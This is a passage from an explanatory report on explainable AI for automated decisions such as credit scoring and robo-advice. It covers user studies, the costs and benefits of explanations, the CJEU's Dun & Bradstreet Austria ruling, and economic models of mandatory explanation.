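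These tools can still mislead. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), they rely on the assumptions that a change shown on the screen corresponds to something a person can do, and that the model will stay the same while the person does it. For example, someone who changes jobs to earn more may lose points for having just started a job.

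People also don't always want counterfactuals. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that users liked them only after a bad outcome, such as a refused loan. "What if" tools therefore make sense for refusals, but not for most approvals.

Saliency maps suit someone who can judge whether the highlighted area makes sense. A radiologist can see that a model has responded to a mark on the edge of a scan, but a patient may see only a coloured picture.

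The practitioner must also decide how many factors to show, and whether to show their weights. A short list is easier to read and leaves out the lower-ranked factors, which are the least reliable. A layered explanation gives the main reason first and lets people open more detail, so it can serve both customers and auditors. Many customers will read only the first layer, so that layer must not mislead on its own.

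Decision logs are mainly for investigators and courts, who need to find out months later what happened in a particular case. The practitioner has to decide what to record and how long to keep it, taking cost into account.

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, match six types of technique to audiences. They recommend only counterfactuals for the people a decision affects. They assign methods like LIME and SHAP to developers and auditors, and consider newer techniques that trace calculations inside a neural network suitable for developers.

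### Whether lay users benefit

There is good reason to doubt that lists of factors help lay people. *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* (Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell, 2023) reports an experiment with Robex, which recommended one of five fictitious life insurance contracts with different levels of risk. Robex's explanations did little to improve people's understanding or judgement, and conversations raised their trust even when the advice was wrong, either too risky or too cautious.

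The participants then decided whether the contract suited them. According to Bertrand, they also had to estimate its risk on a scale from 1 to 5, say what share of the contract was in a euro fund, and identify the personal characteristic that had most influenced the advice.

The French supervisor ACPR also reports in *La motivation du conseil par les robo-advisors* (2023) ("Justifying robo-advisers' advice") that less educated participants understood the bad advice less well but were more likely to accept it. But the groups were small. Even with good and bad advice combined, only 64 people are on each side when one explanation format is compared with no explanation. That is enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily miss a small one.

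A much larger trial with real customers also found no benefit. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) studied 4,645 contracts at a French robo-adviser over 105 days. Customers accepted the recommended level of risk in 55.26% of contracts with an explanation and 54.63% without one. By a rough calculation, these figures are compatible with an explanation lowering acceptance by about two percentage points, raising it by three and a half, or anything in between.

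This trial has two important limitations. The chart showed what was typical of people with the same risk score, not how the customer's own answers had produced that score, so it was hardly a local explanation. Acceptance is also a poor measure of benefit, because a good explanation should lead people to reject bad advice.

Other studies are more encouraging about counterfactuals. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tested several kinds of explanation on 286 people and reported benefits from counterfactuals. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) found that counterfactuals and ordinary explanations each helped people predict reoffending in some respects, but neither improved all three of the qualities measured: accuracy, fairness and reliability.

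Explanations can even do harm by making people complacent. The CERRE study cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. It also describes a possible remedy, which is to include reasons not to rely on the recommendation. For Robex, that might mean telling customers that it has no information about their debts.

### Testing an explanation with its users

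Maxwell and Dumas recommend giving a system's intended users tasks to do with it and then interviewing them. Four or five people may be enough to show whether an explanation makes sense, but reliable measurements can take hundreds. The study lists seven things to measure, including satisfaction, trust, understanding and performance. The Robex results suggest prioritizing understanding and performance over trust.

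A good test of an explanation has to include wrong decisions. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, included them in an online experiment on credit decisions, which tested whether different kinds of explanation helped people spot errors caused by incorrect data or by flaws in the algorithm's logic.

The results also need to be compared with those of a group that receives no explanation. Suppose that, without an explanation, 60% of people accept good advice and 40% accept bad advice, and that an explanation raises these figures to 80% and 60%. People would be no better at telling good advice from bad, and the number who accept bad advice would rise by half. A company that tested only good advice would miss this and conclude that its explanation worked.

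## Weighing costs against benefits, with a credit refusal worked through

An explanation can suit its audience and still have costs that outweigh its benefits, so Beaudouin and colleagues ask the practitioner to compare its benefits with seven kinds of cost, some of which are easy to overlook.

### The seven costs

Design is a cost because machine learning systems have no built-in way of explaining their outputs. Engineers have to add one, and they can rarely reuse it unchanged elsewhere. For example, a supplier that sells a scoring tool to a French public authority must be able to give the weights applied to each person, but a private customer in another country may not need them. According to the long report, organisations told Britain's data protection regulator that cost and resources were their main reason for not providing explanations.

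Lost accuracy is a cost of explainability if a company has to choose a simpler model that makes more mistakes. In the long report, Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of money laundering, citing estimates from 2017 that criminal transfers made up 1–2% of global GDP and that the authorities seized less than 1% of that money. A banking trade body reported in 2018 that banks were not adopting better detection systems partly because the systems had to be explainable. World GDP was then about $80 trillion, so seizing one more percentage point of the criminal money would have recovered roughly $8–16 billion a year. These figures indicate how much better detection could be worth, but not how much accuracy an explainable system would have lost.

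Decision logs take up storage and may contain personal data that privacy law requires a company to delete as soon as possible. The long report mentions a proposed "black box" for autonomous vehicles that could store only the last three hours of driving. It also describes automated passport gates, which generally should not keep travellers' data. If a gate rejects someone and keeps no record, the traveller can't find out why, and it is hard to test whether the gate rejects people with certain skin colours more often.

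Trade secrets lose their value if a company has to publish them. A small credit-scoring firm may have little to sell except its method, so forced disclosure could hurt it more than it would hurt a large competitor.

Explanations can also help people cheat. A money launderer who learns that transfers above a certain amount trigger an alert will send smaller ones. This risk depends heavily on the audience, because a bank can show its regulator the full rule without telling its customers.

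Giving a reason also limits what the decision-maker can do later. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused them a loan because they had been in their job for less than a year. The bank may then find it awkward to lend to someone else with a new job, even if that person has large savings. Beaudouin and colleagues count this as a cost, but it partly benefits applicants by making arbitrary treatment harder.

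Finally, explanation requirements can slow innovation. The long report borrows the example of a smart toaster whose maker might abandon the idea if the toaster had to explain why it classified the bread as ready. This cost overlaps with the cost of design, so the practitioner should count only the harm from the delay here and the engineers' time under design.

### How much accuracy is lost

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability is a "myth". According to *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022), she showed that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features. *Transparent AI* (2025) notes that the gap in accuracy may be larger for data with very many dimensions or subtle patterns.

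Recent results for data in tables mostly support Rudin, provided that the developer chooses the right interpretable model. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three black-box models with three interpretable ones on seven datasets, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, scored 0.701 against 0.716 for the best black box on one dataset, but only 0.358 against 0.974 on another. A new neural network designed to be interpretable came within about 0.02 of the best black box, or beat it, on six datasets and was 0.064 behind on the seventh.

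Interpretable models can have other drawbacks. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Methods that try to make the model as compact as possible took significantly longer to train. This inconveniences the developer, but it is much less serious than a wrong diagnosis or an unfair refusal.

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, measured the cost in money. Zhang used data on 176,961 households from an experiment in which a retailer mailed a $10 discount at random, and looked for the most profitable rule for choosing recipients that a salesperson could state in one sentence. The best rule had three clauses about when customers had spent money. It earned 7.5% less profit than the best black box, a difference of 23 cents per customer, but 16% more than treating all customers alike.

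This standard is demanding because the sentence has to be the entire rule. A retailer that kept its black box and disclosed only the main factors would not lose those 23 cents. The 7.5% is a loss to the retailer but not necessarily to society, since customers may keep some of the money. For a particular system, the practitioner can get a better estimate by training an interpretable model on the same data and comparing the two models' errors.

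### Two rules for choosing

Let B(e) be the total benefit of an explanation e to everyone affected, and C(e) its total cost. Its net social benefit is

N(e) = B(e) − C(e)

Beaudouin and colleagues require only that N(e) be positive in the workshop paper, but in the long report they look for the explanation with the largest N(e). The invented scores below illustrate the difference.

| Explanation | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit | Net benefit if benefits triple |
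|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare notice that an algorithm made the decision | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Main factors plus a counterfactual | 6 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Full formula | 8 | 7 | 1 | 17 |

All three explanations pass the workshop paper's test, but the long report's rule selects the one that gives the main factors plus a counterfactual. Disclosing the full formula instead would add 2 points of benefit but 4 points of cost.

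If the stakes are higher and the benefits triple while the costs stay the same, the full formula scores higher, by 17 points to 15. The two options tie at 9 points when the benefits double, and above that level the formula is better. This is the long report's "sliding scale", in which higher stakes justify more expensive explanations.

The benefits grow in this way only if someone can use the explanation. An auditor may learn a great deal from a formula that is useless to a customer who can't read it. The practitioner therefore has to consider each audience's benefit separately before adding them up.

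### The refused phone contract

A dispute in Austria shows how much people can disagree about the right level of explanation. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain, but the company replied that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce that judgment, and CK went to another court, which appointed an expert and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

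| Question | What the company disclosed | What the expert wanted | What the Court required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data did the company use? | "Certain socio-demographic data" | All the data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | Enough for CK to understand which of her data the company used |
| How did the data lead to the result? | A score, and a statement that the data had equal weight | The formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value | The procedure and principles actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form |
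| How can CK check the explanation? | Nothing further | Scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's | If the real profile differed from the disclosed score, an explanation of the difference |

The company's explanation was brief, and CK could not have learned the reason for the refusal from it. The score the company gave CK indicated very good credit, but the operator had refused a €10 contract because of poor credit.

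The expert's list would have solved that problem but created another. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual as sufficient, that is, a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

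The Court makes that suggestion in its reasoning, but the operative part, which contains its formal answers, does not mention counterfactuals. It gives people a right to have the company explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, using relevant information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. A company can therefore choose another format that meets this standard. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Austrian court still has to decide the dispute.

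The company would also have to explain a score from a complicated model. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, cites the case in a white paper warning that credit scores may come to depend on hundreds of interacting variables. The company could rerun such a model with different data to find useful counterfactuals, but it would need to choose a few that the customer could understand.

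The second half of the operative part covers companies that believe an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. They must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

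### What the method would have chosen

The method would probably have led to a similar explanation in CK's case. CK was a member of the public who wanted to understand and challenge a refusal. The contract was small, but a wrong credit rating can also cause trouble with other contracts. For the second step, the company could have rerun its own scoring system with altered data.

A suitable letter would have listed the data that counted most against CK and the changes that would have led to acceptance. It would have revealed much less than the formula. Customers can't change their age, so they could hardly use information about it to game the system, and a counterfactual about age would not have helped CK qualify. But it could have shown whether age made the difference, which would matter if CK suspected discrimination. The formula and the comparison scores would have been more useful to the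 court's expert.

The cost-benefit calculation could also have gone badly wrong. Suppose the company had argued that the benefits in the invented example should be cut to a third because so little was at stake in a €10 contract. The net benefit would then be about −0.3 for the bare notice, −1 for the main factors plus a counterfactual, and about −4.3 for the formula. Giving no explanation scores zero, so both rules would favour it.

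CK's right does not depend on this sum. The GDPR applies when an automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and once it applies, the company has to explain. Costs may affect how it does so, but they can't reduce the explanation below the legal minimum. The practitioner's problem is therefore

maximise B(e) − C(e), where e must belong to L

L is the set of explanations that satisfy the law. In CK's case, neither the bare notice nor the formula on its own is in L, which leaves the main factors plus a counterfactual, even though that option scores −1. The formula contains more information than the letter but still falls short of the legal minimum, so meeting that minimum depends on more than the amount of information.

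Beaudouin and colleagues partly allow for this. They recommend cost-benefit analysis where the law has not specified the form of explanation, and they consider regulation in the first step of their method. But their statement that net social benefit "should remain positive" has no exception for legal rights, and a company that read it out of context could draw the wrong conclusion.

### What the calculation can miss

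Nobody knows the value of CK's understanding of her credit score, and many costs are just as hard to measure. Beaudouin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest rating each cost low, medium or high, then comparing it with benefits scored in a similar way. This makes people consider costs they might have forgotten, and it is enough to reject an explanation with a low benefit and a high cost, but it helps less with close decisions. If both of the fuller explanations in the table had a "high" benefit, the ratings would hide the extra 2 points that the formula gives one of them, and the practitioner could not tell when higher stakes justified choosing that one.

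The company pays for explanations, but many of the benefits go to other people, so it will tend to provide too few if it considers only its own interests. Beaudouin and colleagues say that regulation must correct for this.

Regulation does this only if breaking the rules is expensive enough. Zhang imagines a retailer with 10 million customers that would lose $2.3 million a month by switching to the one-sentence rule. If the fine for not explaining were $20 million and the retailer had a 10% chance of paying it, the expected fine would be $2 million, so the retailer might decide to take the risk. The example is rough, because it compares a monthly loss with a single expected fine, and a $10 discount is unlikely to have the significant effects that trigger the GDPR's duty to explain.

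The list of seven costs also omits harm to the people who receive explanations, such as over-reliance on bad advice. According to *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), people given a partial explanation may also misunderstand how a model behaves and then do something that makes them worse off.

Explanations also take time to read, as the CERRE study notes. If a bank employee checks 100 alerts a day and each explanation takes two minutes to read, reading them takes more than three hours a day. The practitioner can add reading time and over-reliance to the list.

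### Impact assessment and review

A company that does its own weighing has an obvious incentive to exaggerate the costs. For risky systems, the long report recommends a procedure based on the safety rules for offshore oil rigs:

1. The operator of the AI system lists everything that could go wrong, including harm to society. One example is that investigators can't find the cause of an accident because there are no logs.
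2. The operator estimates how severe each harm would be and multiplies this by its probability.
3. The operator proposes measures, including explanations, to reduce each risk to an acceptable level. Warnings in the user's manual cover the risks that remain.
4. An independent regulator challenges the assessment and improves the measures where necessary.
5. The final measures become binding, and the regulator can audit the operator and impose penalties.

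For less risky systems, Beaudouin and colleagues think an internal committee may be enough. It would include experts in machine learning and in the system's field of use, who would assess the system before release and deal with disputed cases afterwards.

This procedure makes it harder for a company to dismiss an explanation as too expensive. But reducing a risk to an acceptable level is a different aim from maximising net social benefit, and several explanations might reduce the risk enough. A regulator could combine the two aims by asking the operator to choose the explanation with the largest net social benefit among those that make the risk acceptable.

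### Economic models of mandatory explanations

Economists have studied what happens when a regulator requires explanations. In the model by Mohammadi and colleagues, two companies sell an AI-based product, such as a loan. A customer's satisfaction with one of them is

u = V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

V is the basic value of the product, q its quality, θ how much the customer cares about quality, and p the price. The last term is the customer's dissatisfaction with the explanation. The distance |x − e| measures how poorly the company's type of explanation suits the customer, and t is how much that mismatch matters. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 for none to 1 for a full explanation.

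When ξ is 1, the last term disappears, and the two companies' explanations are equally good for everyone. Customers like this, but the companies have one less way to differ from each other, so they compete harder on price. In some cases both would lose money and leave the market, and customers would lose the product. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that requiring full explanations can make everyone worse off, including the customers the requirement was meant to help.

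They found that a mandatory level of explanation, if the regulator chose it well, never produced less total welfare than a voluntary scheme, though it sometimes only matched it, so they do not conclude that regulators should leave companies alone. The best mandatory level was sometimes less than a full explanation. This supports the long report's approach of looking for the best level rather than following a rule that more explanation is always better.

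The model assumes that explanations cost nothing to produce, do not reduce accuracy and reveal no useful secrets. The harm therefore comes from stronger price competition, which is not among the seven costs. It also treats an explanation as something customers enjoy, like a better product, and does not include the value to someone like CK of being able to challenge a decision.

Outside review can also affect how much companies invest in explainability. Lambin and Raizonville's *From black box to glass box* models companies that face costly and imperfect audits. If explainability doesn't affect how well audits work, the audits encourage companies to invest in it. But if explainability makes audits much more effective, a company with something to hide may prefer an opaque algorithm. A regulator that uses the long report's procedure should therefore avoid letting companies easily escape scrutiny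 by choosing opaque algorithms.

Banning complex models is one way to avoid this, but Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, found a better option in most circumstances. They built a credit-scoring model from more than 500 characteristics of over 200,000 borrowers. An unregulated lender would have been 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. A simple, fully transparent model reduced this gap by only 1 point and was considerably worse at predicting repayment.

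The researchers then let the lender keep a complex model, provided that a short explanation of it satisfied the regulator. An explanation of the model's average behaviour reduced the gap to 0.9 points. An explanation focused on the characteristics most closely related to differences between the groups reduced it almost to zero, and the predictions remained good. The advantage of this approach shrinks if the lender's aims differ greatly from the regulator's, or if a simple model loses little accuracy. In this example, the regulator did best by first deciding which harm to prevent, then asking for an explanation that would reveal it.
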